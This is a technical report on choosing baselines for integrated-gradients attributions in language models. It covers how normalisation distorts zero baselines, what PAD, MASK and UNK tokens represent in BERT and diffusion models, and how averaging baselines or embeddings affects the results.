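Here u_w is the word's embedding, ū is the average embedding weighted by word frequency, and G is a matrix that describes how the vectors for context words vary. The right-hand side is a squared distance from ū, so a word that carries no information has embedding ū. Oyama and colleagues expect "a" and "the" to be very close to ū. Zero therefore represents an uninformative word well only if ū is near zero.

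All of this concerns word2vec. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured BERT's word embeddings, grouping the words by how frequent they are in Wikipedia:

| Frequency rank | Average distance from zero | Average distance from the three nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
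| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

More common words tend to have shorter embeddings, which gives the all-zero baseline some support, but the embeddings of the most common words are only about a third shorter than those of rare words. If "the" and "of" represent unimportance, the all-zero embedding is still far from their embeddings.

Long vectors aren't a reliable sign of importance either. In the transformer that *Traveling Words* (2023) examines, "for", "an", "on" and "in" have the shortest embeddings, as expected, but the longest belong to rarely used tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate". *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) offers a likely reason. Rare words get so few updates that their embeddings stay correlated with their random starting values, so their length is partly random.

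Frequency is also a poor guide to how much a word matters in a particular task. For example, "not" is among the most common words in English, but it can reverse the sentiment of a review.

BERT does play down common words, but at a later stage. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measured the transformed vectors that BERT's attention mechanism adds together. Their length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank, so frequent words tend to contribute shorter vectors. The evidence is mixed for the context-dependent vectors that BERT computes for each word. *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) averaged these vectors for each word and found no linear relation between squared norm and log frequency, but *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites two studies that found norms correlated with frequency.

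The premise is only partly true. Common words tend to have shorter embeddings, but those embeddings don't approach zero, and common words aren't necessarily unimportant. The argument also assumes that an embedding's length affects the network's output, but the first operation a transformer applies to an embedding often removes its length.

### What normalisation does to the path

The operation is called normalisation, and it keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simple form, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

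RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both LayerNorm and RMSNorm then apply learned adjustments that don't affect the argument here. Zhang and Sennrich write the RMSNorm formula without ε, a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Without it, the output at the zero vector would be 0/0.

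Zhang and Sennrich prove that rescaling the input of RMSNorm leaves its output unchanged, because doubling x also doubles the denominator. This is a problem for a path that starts at zero. The following calculation, including the example, is elementary and doesn't come from a published paper.

Suppose that the interpolated vector goes straight into RMSNorm and that the rest of the network sees only the result. If we ignore ε, then F(cx) = F(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c gives

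∇F(cx) · x = 0

With a zero baseline, every point on IG's path has the form αx. At each of these points, the slopes, each multiplied by the matching entry of x, add up to zero. Averaging over the path therefore gives attributions that sum to zero, however large F(x) − F(0) is. The output changes only extremely close to α = 0, where ε is no longer negligible.

Take x = (3, 4), and let F be the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The root mean square of 3 and 4 is √12.5, or 3.54, so F(x) = 3/3.54 = 0.85. F(0) is 0, so the attributions should sum to 0.85. The slopes at αx are

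∂F/∂x₁ = 0.181/α and ∂F/∂x₂ = −0.136/α

The second slope is negative because raising x₂ increases the denominator. Multiplying the slopes by 3 and 4 gives 0.543/α and −0.543/α, which cancel at every α. With 100 steps, the average of 1/α over the grid is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or 5.19. The two coordinates therefore receive attributions of +2.82 and −2.82.

The next table includes ε, set to 10⁻⁵, a common value.

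| Steps | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum (should be 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.82 | −2.81 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4.03 | −3.63 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | −3.65 | 0.80 |
| Exact integral | 4.49 | −3.65 | 0.85 |

More steps do correct the sum, but getting within 5 per cent takes about 11,000. The exact attributions are also strange, because one coordinate gets more than five times the whole output and the other gets a negative attribution that cancels most of it. If ε is ten times smaller, the exact attributions grow to 5.12 and −4.27, although the output changes by less than a millionth. The attributions of single dimensions therefore depend on a constant chosen to prevent division by zero.

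People who explain text usually add up the scores across each token's dimensions. This removes this last oddity, since the exact sum is 0.85 for any small ε, but it doesn't remove the numerical problem. A transformer normalises each token's vector separately, so the cancellation happens within each token, and on an ordinary grid every token's score is close to zero and depends on ε. If the software then divides the scores by their norm, as Captum's tutorial does, these small scores become a heat map that looks normal.

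We can also work out what that heat map shows. Away from zero, the gradient at αx is the gradient at x divided by α, so the m-step attribution of each dimension is gradient times input multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The residues of the token scores are also proportional to those of gradient times input, as long as the grid is too coarse to capture the change near zero. In this extreme case, IG takes a hundred times as much computation and ranks the tokens in the same order as the method it was meant to improve on. Experiments on BERT have found that zero-baseline IG matches gradient times input, though this could have other causes.

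### Published results on normalisation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding fact about gradient times input. When they trace attributions backwards through LayerNorm, the total shrinks by the factor

1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x)) = ε / (ε + Var(x))

where Var(x) is the variance of the entries. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁵, about one part in 100,000 survives. Ali and colleagues call this a "relevance collapse".

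*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) extends the result to IG. It proves that for LayerNorm without learned adjustments, IG from a zero baseline tends to zero as ε shrinks if the number of steps stays fixed. The proof applies the single-gradient result at each grid point and exchanges the limit with the finite sum. The condition on the steps is essential because, for any fixed ε, enough steps recover the correct total, as in the table above.

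They also measured completeness errors on seven large vision transformers, using 50 steps and the logit of the predicted class. The average error was 6.2 for IG with a zero baseline and 8.3 for gradient times input, which does not guarantee completeness relative to that baseline. On CLIP-H, IG's error was much larger, at 8.2 against 1.3 for gradient times input. In a test that removes the highest-ranked parts of a picture, where higher scores are better, a random ranking averaged 25.4, gradient times input 30.7 and IG 32.1. IG therefore improved very little on gradient times input, despite using 50 times as many gradients. However, these are all image models, and whole networks contain much besides a single LayerNorm. The proposition also applies to LayerNorm in a text model, but we can't infer from these measurements how large the error is there.

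Both papers propose fixing normalisation by treating the denominator as a constant when computing gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this turns LayerNorm into a linear layer, and that a similar rule works for RMSNorm. In the example, F becomes x₁/3.54, and gradient times input gives 0.85 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Together with similar changes to other layers, this fix raised the score of gradient times input in the picture-removal test from 30.7 to 45.1.

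This repair suits methods that take a single gradient at the input, but using it in IG from zero would be a mistake. At the point αx, the denominator is α times as large as at x, so the repaired slope still grows as 1/α. By the same arithmetic as before, 100 steps would give x₁ an attribution of 4.40 instead of 0.85.

### When the problem weakens

Real language models rarely match the extreme case exactly. BERT adds two vectors to each word vector, one for the word's position and one for which of two texts it belongs to, and then normalises the sum. If the baseline sets only the word vectors to zero, the path runs from p to p + w, where w is the word vector and p is everything added to it, so the path no longer lies on a line through zero. For example, if w = (3, 4) and p = (0, 1), F rises from 0 to 0.73 along the path, and integrated gradients with 100 steps recovers 0.71 of that.

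How much this helps depends on the length of p, because the output changes fastest where αw is about as long as p. If p is very short, the change is nearly as sharp as before. If the software scales the whole sum, including p, down to zero, the problem returns in full. Leaving p in place also changes what the baseline means. Normalisation stretches p to the usual length, so the rest of the network receives a full-sized vector representing a position without a word rather than a blank input.

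A second solution is to start the interpolation after the normalisation. The path then runs from zero to the normalised vector (0.85, 1.13). F is the first coordinate of that vector, so one step attributes 0.85 to the first coordinate and 0 to the second. On BERT, this happens when the user attaches IG to the output of the whole embedding layer rather than to the table of word vectors. Two implementations that both report "a zero baseline" can therefore compute quite different attributions.

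Even then, BERT normalises again after its first attention layer. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) shows that scaling the input to a stack of attention layers without biases or skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) scales the output by the same factor, as long as the attention weights stay the same. A later normalisation can then remove the change of scale. BERT's biases and changing attention weights prevent an exact cancellation, but starting the path after the first normalisation doesn't guarantee that it is smooth.

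### The jump near zero in decoders

Decoders, which generate text one token at a time, are laid out differently. Most current ones keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads a normalised copy and adds its result to the original. The original stays unnormalised, so the embedding's length still matters after the first normalisation. Many recent decoders also encode positions inside the attention mechanism, so the input has no position vector to make changes along the path more gradual.

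As α grows from 0 to 1 in such a model, the embedding in the residual stream grows steadily, which changes the output along the whole path. The normalised copy jumps from zero to nearly its full size close to α = 0 and barely changes after that. IG handles the steady growth well but can miss the jump.

A small extension of the example shows both parts. Let the output be 0.1x₁ plus the first coordinate after RMSNorm, where 0.1x₁ represents the residual stream. For x = (3, 4), the total change is 0.30 + 0.85 = 1.15. With 100 steps and an ε of 10⁻⁵, the attributions sum to 0.31, which includes all of the residual stream's 0.30 and about 1 per cent of the 0.85 jump from RMSNorm.

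The residual stream helps only as far as the model relies on the unnormalised vector. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* describes a model that learned to ignore the scale of its input despite its residual stream, by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to. That model was trained on a task about three-dimensional shapes, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to learn the same behaviour. But if a language model's first layers do add long vectors to the stream, the embedding's own length will matter little.

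The width of the jump follows from the formula for RMSNorm. The normalised vector reaches 71 per cent of its final length when the mean square of αx equals ε, which happens at

α* = √(εd) / |x|

where d is the number of dimensions and |x| is the norm of the embedding. A larger ε widens the jump, and a longer embedding narrows it. At a given norm, more dimensions widen it, because each entry is smaller. *Traveling Words* reports an average norm of 3.959 for embeddings with 768 dimensions, which gives these values:

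| ε | α* | Evenly spaced steps needed to capture 95 per cent of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.022 | about 450 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 | about 1,400 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000007 | about 1.4 million |

The step counts are also calculated directly, assuming that the output responds linearly to the normalised vector and that the sum uses the slope at the far end of each step, as in the formula from the 2017 paper. Using the slope in the middle of each step reduces the counts to less than a tenth. An ordinary computation can therefore resolve the jump for a decoder with an ε of 10⁻⁵, but no evenly spaced grid of practical size can resolve it when ε is 10⁻¹².

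The completeness error reveals the missed jump. In the extended example, the output difference is 1.15 and the attributions sum to 0.31, so the error is 0.84, almost exactly the size of the jump. Going from 50 to 100 steps only reduces the error from 0.85 to 0.84, so someone who checked only whether the token scores had stopped changing could easily conclude that they had converged and miss the jump.

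However, a large error doesn't prove that normalisation near zero caused it. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with a maximum-entropy baseline instead of zero in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*. In their tests, the gradient was near zero along most of the path and large only in narrow stretches, whose location varied from text to text. For the larger BERT model on news articles, more than 60 of 100 texts reached an error below 5 per cent within 100 steps, but a few still had errors of over 100 per cent with more than 1,000 steps. The error didn't always fall as the number of steps rose, so a single low value can be luck. The researchers recommend raising the number of steps separately for each text, for example by doubling it, until the error settles at a low value.

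Capturing a jump at zero takes less computation if more of the points are placed there. Gauss-Legendre integration, a standard alternative to even spacing, concentrates its points near both ends of the path. With 50 points, the first is at about α = 0.0006, compared with 0.02 on an even grid. That should suit a zero baseline in a decoder, although Makino and colleagues got consistently better results from even spacing with their baseline, where sharp changes could occur anywhere along the path.

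## What do padding, mask and unknown tokens offer instead?

PAD, MASK and UNK are entries in the model's own vocabulary, so a baseline built from them is at least an input the model can receive. It also avoids most of the problems with normalisation near zero, because the path from a special token's embedding to a word's embedding passes through the zero vector only if the two point in exactly opposite directions. The baseline's meaning depends on how the token got its embedding and how the rest of the network learned to use it.

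### Does training change the PAD vector?

PAD is the usual baseline for text, according to Sanyal and Ren. Enguehard objects that the PAD embedding is untrained and writes it as a row of zeros, but Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that pre-training or fine-tuning may update it. The disagreement matters because if the embedding is all zeros, the PAD baseline is the same as a zero baseline.

The PAD vector in BERT's released weights isn't zero. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?*, a user printed the embeddings of the smaller BERT model. The PAD row begins −0.0102, −0.0614, −0.0264, and these values are about as large as those for ordinary tokens. The user had expected zeros because PyTorch, the library the software runs on, normally starts the padding row at zero and leaves it there. According to PyTorch's documentation, quoted in the notes *torch.nn.Embeddingsのpadding_idx引数*,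 padding doesn't contribute to the gradient, so its vector stays fixed.

The padding row is non-zero because BERT uses its embedding table twice. It looks up the input tokens in the table, and in pre-training it also compares its output with every row to guess hidden words. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists this sharing, called weight tying, as the default for BERT. PyTorch's rule only blocks gradients that come from looking a token up, so gradients from other uses of the table can still change the padding row. A user in another forum thread, *What happens when we don't set padding_idx?*, showed this with a toy example. The user added up all the entries of a small table and took one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, and every entry of the padding row moved from 0 to −0.1.

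The formula for BERT's guesses shows which way the PAD row moves. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, write the probability of token v at a hidden position as

p(v) = exp(e_v · h) / Σᵤ exp(e_u · h)

Here h is the network's output vector at that position, e_v is the embedding of v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including PAD. Training minimises −log p of the correct word. The gradient of this loss with respect to the PAD embedding is p(PAD) × h, as long as PAD isn't the correct word. PAD is never the correct word in the masking code that *Mask Denoising Strategy for Pre trained Models* (2022) reproduces, because that code doesn't select special tokens for prediction. Each hidden word therefore moves the PAD embedding slightly in the direction opposite to h, which makes PAD a less likely prediction. These updates get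 smaller as p(PAD) approaches zero.

Sinha Roy and Kundu are right that pre-training updates PAD, at least in BERT. Enguehard is right in a narrower sense, because these updates come almost entirely from PAD's role as a wrong answer in the output layer and hardly at all from its use as an input. Fine-tuning probably adds little. When Devlin, Chang and colleagues fine-tune the model in *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced it, they replace the output layer for words with a small one that has a row for each label. The embedding table then no longer serves as an output, which removes the main source of updates to PAD.

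The forum's explanation depends on the model having been trained with Hugging Face's code, but Google trained BERT with its own code, so the PAD row may not have started at zero. For RoBERTa, PyText, a Facebook library, contains code that sets the padding row to zero before pre-training, and Hugging Face lists tied embeddings as the default there too. RoBERTa's PAD vector should therefore have moved away from zero in the same way, though this is inferred from the code and not checked against the weights. Anyone who uses PAD can check whether a particular model's PAD vector is zero by printing that row of its embedding table.

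### A row of padding in plain sight

The PAD vector normally has no effect, whatever its values, because models receive an attention mask along with the text. The mask is a list that marks each position as visible or hidden, and *TLM* (2023) explains that its original purpose was to hide padding.

To build a PAD baseline, Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for an explanation library, replaces the words of a review with PAD but keeps the review's original attention mask. That mask marks the word positions as visible, so the model attends to PAD tokens that would ordinarily be masked out.

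The padding tokens that replace words in the baseline can't be hidden with the attention mask, because the mask is part of the function that IG explains, and that function has to stay the same along the whole path from the baseline to the actual text. If the mask hid the word positions, the real words at the end of the path would have no effect on the output either, and they would all get an attribution of zero. If the mask switched from hidden to visible partway along the path, the output would jump there, and the gradients with respect to the embeddings would not include the jump. The true padding after the end of a review can stay hidden, since it is the same in the input and the baseline.

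Nothing in BERT's training resembles a whole row of visible PADs, and even a single one would be rare. Training occasionally replaces a word with a random token, which the code in *Mask Denoising Strategy for Pre trained Models* draws from the entire vocabulary, including special tokens. These replacements affect 1.5 per cent of positions, and BERT has 30,522 tokens, so PAD would appear as a visible token about once in two million positions. Even then, it would be surrounded by real words, and the model would have to treat it as an error and guess the original.

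### What MASK learns to stand for

Devlin and colleagues select 15 per cent of the tokens in each sequence for prediction. They replace 80 per cent of the selected tokens with MASK and 10 per cent with a random token, and leave the other 10 per cent unchanged. MASK therefore fills about 12 per cent of all positions, some 240,000 times as many as a visible PAD fills. At each MASK, the network has to predict the missing word from the surrounding text. As an input, MASK marks the place of a word hidden from the model.

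Enguehard argues for MASK as the baseline, though he admits that a trained token sounds like the opposite of an uninformative one. Nothing in training controls where the PAD vector lies, he argues, so it could happen to be close to some words and far from others. If it were close to "awful", that word would look unimportant. MASK replaces random words throughout pre-training, which should ideally make it equally close to every word.

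The claim about distances is the weak part of this argument. BERT's training rewards correct guesses but has no term for the distance between MASK and the words, and in general no vector in 768 dimensions can be equally far from 30,000 others. A vector of zeros also seems unlikely to nearly coincide with a word in BERT. In the measurements by Li and colleagues, even the 100 most common words were farther from zero, on average, than from their nearest neighbours. The better reason to prefer MASK is that the network was trained on inputs that contain it. MASK did better than PAD for ordinary IG in Enguehard's tests on sentiment classifiers.

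Meng and colleagues show that a language model can treat MASK differently from real words. They fed 5 million tokens of text to a 12-layer RoBERTa model, first with 15 per cent of the tokens masked and then with none masked. For each layer, they counted the dimensions required to capture 90 per cent of the variance in the token vectors. The count was generally lower for the unmasked text, and the gap was largest in the deeper layers. They conclude that the model reserves some of its dimensions for MASK.

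This result is about the vectors inside the network, so it doesn't measure how far the MASK embedding is from the embeddings of words. But it suggests a complication for IG, because moving from MASK to "delightful" both adds the word's meaning and fills a gap. Some of the attribution may come from filling the gap, and any other word in that position would have received that part too.

Fine-tuning adds a second complication, because MASK doesn't appear in it. Devlin and colleagues saw this mismatch as a drawback and introduced the random and unchanged tokens to reduce it. A sentiment classifier is fine-tuned on complete reviews, so it never has to learn how to use the dimensions reserved for MASK. According to Meng and colleagues, fine-tuning either trains these dimensions from scratch or leaves them unused. They kept MASK out of the main network during pre-training, and the resulting models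 did better on standard language tests. The main network of such a model would have had no more training on MASK than on PAD, so the recommendation to use MASK depends on how the model was trained, not just on whether its vocabulary has a mask token.

A more direct remedy is to mask some words during fine-tuning too, so that the classifier learns to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* credits Madsen and colleagues with this step. Even then, a baseline made only of masks may be unlike the model's training inputs, because BERT's pre-training selects only 15 per cent of each sequence for possible masking and leaves the rest intact.

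### The unknown token

The meaning of UNK depends mostly on the tokenizer. In a model with a whole-word vocabulary, UNK replaces every word too rare to have its own entry. Its embedding is then learned from many different names, misspellings and technical terms, so it ends up representing a kind of average over rare words rather than over all words. A classifier can also learn that UNK itself is evidence for a class, as in the example of the misspelt insults.

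BERT's tokenizer splits most unfamiliar words into known pieces, so it uses UNK mainly for symbols it can't split. The UNK embedding therefore gets less training, and little of that training involves ordinary rare words.

Fine-tuning can again change how a model treats UNK. Seldon's second example uses a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews in which UNK replaces every word outside the 10,000 most frequent. UNK is therefore common in these reviews, often in place of a word that expressed an opinion. One negative review complains that an actor's "performance was quite", followed by UNK in place of an adjective. The classifier could have learned from thousands of reviews what such gaps tend to mean.

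### How the output at the baseline varies with length

Sinha Roy and Kundu prefer MASK to PAD because they want the model's output at the baseline to be near zero, as the original IG paper advises. They measured the output for sequences of each token repeated, at five lengths. The two right-hand columns below were added for this report and convert those outputs, assuming that they are logits, log(p / (1 − p)).

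| Maximum length in tokens | Output at MASK | Output at PAD | Probability at MASK, if a logit | Probability at PAD, if a logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

At a single token, there is almost no difference between MASK and PAD, but from 10 tokens upwards, the output for MASK is clearly closer to zero. The output for PAD falls until 50 tokens and then rises again.

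How much these values show about neutrality depends on the type of output, but Sinha Roy and Kundu don't name it or the model. The values can't be probabilities, because some are above 1. If they are logits, as in the right-hand columns, the classifier gives the two classes almost equal probability for a row of 25 or more masks. Such a row would be almost neutral if neutrality means maximum uncertainty. However, a two-class model usually computes a separate raw score for each class, and the probability depends on the difference between the two. If the values are scores of this kind, one near zero is little evidence of neutrality. For example, if the score is 0.07 for "positive" and 3 for "negative", the probability of a positive review is only 5 per cent.

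Even on the favourable reading, the table concerns only the total attribution to be divided among the words, not each word's share. It also doesn't support Sinha Roy and Kundu's explanation for PAD's higher values, that training has updated the PAD embedding, because an embedding that had stayed at zero could produce any output just as well.

Because the baseline's output depends on length, the baseline contributes to differences in attributions between texts of different lengths. With MASK as the baseline, for example, the attributions sum to 1.64 for a one-token review and 2.93 for a 100-token review, even if the model's output is 3 for both. Running the model once on each baseline shows how much of the difference comes from the baseline.

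### Which tokens to replace

The baselines for BERT described so far usually keep the start marker CLS and the separator SEP. The classifier bases its prediction on the output at CLS, so replacing CLS would alter the position used for the prediction as well as remove the words. SEP marks where one text ends and another begins. With both in place, the baseline represents an empty text in the usual format.

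If the software builds the baseline by swapping token IDs, as Seldon's does, the baseline also keeps BERT's position and segment vectors, which still encode how long the text was and where the question ended and the passage began. IG doesn't attribute the effect of this information to any word, because that effect is already part of the model's output at the baseline.

Seldon's code keeps every special token, including UNK, unchanged in the baseline. The tutorial presents the resulting zero attributions as intended. This is reasonable for CLS and SEP, but UNK replaces real words. In the review where UNK replaces the adjective after "quite", that token gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the classifier reacts to it. It would be better to keep structural tokens such as CLS and SEP in the baseline and replace UNK like any other word.

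Another choice is whether to replace all the words at once. Ordinary IG does, so halfway along the path every word is a blend of itself and MASK. Enguehard worries that these blends could give the sentence a quite different meaning. His method, sequential integrated gradients, gives each word its own baseline, which is the original sentence with only that word masked. The path then changes one embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, which is also much closer to how BERT was trained.

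For each word i, the attributions summed over the dimensions of its embedding satisfy

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

Enguehard gives this equation as a form of completeness but doesn't point out that it also lets us score words without computing an integral. The right-hand side is the change in the output when MASK replaces a word, and this is the word's score before the final rescaling, which doesn't affect the ranking. For a 25-word sentence, computing these scores takes 26 runs of the model, while 50 interpolation steps for each word take 1,250 gradients. Enguehard's calculations for 2,000 long film reviews took about five days for BERT. The method needs the integral only to divide a word's score among the dimensions of its embedding, and it then adds those parts up again.

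Masking one word at a time also changes how interacting words share the credit. For the product x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), with zero as the baseline, setting either variable to zero removes the whole output of 6. Each variable gets 6, and the sum is twice the output. Words that say the same thing have the opposite problem. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at (1, 1), again with zero as the baseline. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either variable is removed, so both get a score of zero. A review that is both "superb" and "wonderful" could lose either word and remain clearly positive, and neither would then seem to matter. Ordinary IG gives each variable 0.5. This is the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve, and it returns when only one word changes at a time.

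For BERT on film-review sentences, the sum of Enguehard's scores differed by 4.82 on average from the difference in output between the text and a fully masked version. More integration steps wouldn't close this gap, because each score measures the effect of masking one word while the others stay in place. That suits someone who wants to know what would happen without a particular word. Replacing every word at once is better for dividing up the whole prediction, but it requires a baseline much further from anything BERT saw in training.

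### A model trained on missing words

Diffusion language models come closer to solving that last difficulty. They generate text by starting from masks and filling them in, often several at a time. In training, a noise level t between 0 and 1 sets the probability of masking each token, so the training texts range from unmasked to fully masked. On average, half of the tokens are masked, compared with 12 per cent in BERT. The finished model also performs the task it was trained on, filling in masks, whereas a BERT classifier switches to a different output layer.

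*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and applies IG to its output logits with the MASK embedding as the baseline. The paper's general principle is that an explanation should rely only on altered inputs of a kind that appeared in the model's training. MASK meets this condition because the model has learned to treat it as "no information at this position".

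According to the paper, autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no equivalent of the mask token. Adding one after training doesn't help by itself. Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* points out that a new vocabulary entry has no embedding until someone creates one, so a baseline made from it would depend on an arbitrary starting vector. An autoregressive model does learn to predict words without context at the start of a document, but this doesn't supply a baseline because there are no earlier positions, and IG needs a vector for every position it explains.

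The argument for Steerling is sound for the two ends of the path, but the paper is wrong to describe the whole path as made up of states the model was trained on. In training, a token is either masked or not, so Steerling, like BERT, was never trained on a vector 40 per cent of the way from MASK to "river".

Fully masked prompts may also be rarer in Steerling's training than the range of noise levels suggests. If one noise level applied to the entire sequence and every level were equally likely, a text of n tokens would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of being fully masked, or 1 in 129 for 128 tokens. But Steerling divides its text into blocks and draws a separate noise level for each. If each block had 32 tokens, all four blocks of a 128-token text would be fully masked about once in 1.2 million cases. This rarity doesn't matter if the other tokens keep their real embeddings while one token moves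 from MASK to its own, but the formula in the paper doesn't specify whether they do.

The paper doesn't test the baseline directly either. Its four interpretability measures concern the concepts Steerling uses internally, not the attributions to input tokens, so they don't show that MASK gives better attributions than zero or PAD.

### Does a row of masks still predict something?

One objection is that a model still returns probabilities when given only mask tokens, and these may favour a particular answer. IG would then measure the words' effect relative to that default rather than to a neutral prediction.

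A diffusion model does have this default, but training determines what it should be. The model also learns to predict the words of fully masked texts, and its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each word equals that word's frequency at that position. A well-trained model therefore predicts these frequencies when the whole text is masked. They are a sensible neutral reference for predicting words, so the objection describes the baseline accurately but is not a reason to reject it.

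The objection is stronger against a fine-tuned classifier, because its training doesn't specify an output for a row of masks. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's example, the classifier's default output for a single mask is 1.36. If their outputs are logits, that is a probability of 0.80 for one of the classes. Suppose that this class is "positive" and that a one-word review, "decent", has a logit of 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. The attribution of "decent" is then 1.0 − 1.36 = −0.36, so the explanation shows the review's only word as evidence against "positive", even though the classifier calls the review positive.

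## Does averaging help, over embeddings or over several baselines?

The misleading score of −0.36 for "decent" came from comparing one review with one baseline. Averaging seems to make an explanation less dependent on the choice of baseline, but people use the word for two procedures. The first is to average embeddings into a single vector and run IG once from it. The second is to run IG from many baselines and average the attributions.

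Averaging the attributions from several baselines can give a different result from running IG once from the average baseline. For example, with the function F = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and 3, and (1, 1) gives 2 and 3, so the averages are 2.5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. IG from the mean baseline, (0.5, 0.5), gives 2.625 and 3.125.

A result by Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, explains the gap. They write the model's output as a sum of powers and products of the features' changes from the baseline, and prove that IG divides each product according to the exponents. A term x₁²x₂ gives two-thirds of its value to x₁ and one-third to x₂, while x₁x₂ is worth half to each. For a baseline (a, b), this makes the attribution of x₁

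½ (2 − a)(3 + b)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term in ab, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages whenever a and b vary together. The gap is half their covariance. For (0, 0) and (1, 1) the covariance is 0.25, so the gap is 0.125.

| Baselines | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single mean vector (0.5, 0.5) | 2.625 | 3.125 | 5.75 |
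| (0, 0) and (1, 1), attributions averaged | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), attributions averaged | 2.75 | 3.25 | 6 |
| All four points, attributions averaged | 2.625 | 3.125 | 5.75 |

The mean vector is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so it can't reflect which values occur together. Both procedures would still always agree with a linear model, but a text model has to react to combinations such as "not good".

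### One average vector

The mean embedding baseline puts the same average vector in every word position. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, for example, averages all of RoBERTa's input embeddings. An online textbook chapter, *Deep Model Explainability*, mistakenly says that the mean of the training embeddings is the baseline recommended for text by the original IG paper, which actually recommends zeros.

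The plain vocabulary mean weights every token equally, however common it is. The 100 most common of BERT's 30,522 tokens therefore receive only 0.3 per cent of the weight, although they make up a large part of English text. Nearly all the weight falls on rarer tokens, and the embeddings of the rarest still partly reflect their random starting values.

Weighting each token by its frequency corrects this. Oyama and colleagues found that a word with no information lies exactly at the frequency-weighted mean, which supports the weighted version, though only for word2vec.

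Weighting the mean embedding by word frequency can change the attributions considerably. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with one-dimensional embeddings, with "the" at 0.2, "good" at 1 and "terrible" at −3. Their frequencies are 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and each word adds its embedding to a sentiment classifier's logit. The plain mean is −0.6 and the weighted mean is 0.08. With the plain mean as the baseline, "the" gets an attribution of 0.8, half as much as the 1.6 for "good". With the weighted mean, "the" gets 0.12 and "good" gets 0.92.

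A third option is the mean embedding of the training set, with each word weighted by its frequency there. In film reviews, this moves the baseline towards words like "film" and "movie", so they lose some of their attribution. The mean could instead be taken separately at each position, but the later positions would then represent only the long texts, or mostly padding if the code includes it.

Averaging also shortens vectors, because different directions partly cancel. If BERT's embeddings had a length of 1.2 and pointed in unrelated directions, their plain mean would have a length of about 0.007. The mean baseline would then be almost the same as the zero baseline, with the same trouble near normalisation layers. Real embeddings can share a common direction, which would keep the mean longer. Schakel and Wilson's physics vectors did, but vectors trained on Wikipedia did not. Anyone comparing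 the zero and mean baselines should therefore check the length of the mean first.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a *uniform* baseline is an image whose pixels are drawn uniformly at random from the valid range. The equivalent for text draws every entry of an embedding uniformly at random between two limits. "Uniform" here does not mean giving all tokens equal weight in a mean, or predicting all classes with equal probability.

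Unlike pixels, embeddings have no valid range, so the user has to set the limits for sampling random baselines. A vector with 768 entries drawn uniformly between −a and a has a length of about 16a. Setting a to 0.075 gives a length of 1.2, similar to a BERT embedding. Setting a to 1, to cover a few unusually large entries, gives a vector about 13 times as long as a typical word embedding.

In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a random vector of length 1.2 is about 1.70 away from nearly every word embedding of the same length, give or take 0.03. Noise is therefore almost equally far from all words, as Sinha Roy and Kundu hoped MASK would be. But the model was not trained on such vectors, and its output on them could be anything, which suggests that equal distance is a weak reason to choose a baseline.

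### Expected gradients

A single random vector also gives a different explanation each time someone draws a new one. The obvious remedy is to draw many and average the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients. For baselines x′ from a distribution D, they define

EGᵢ(x) = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

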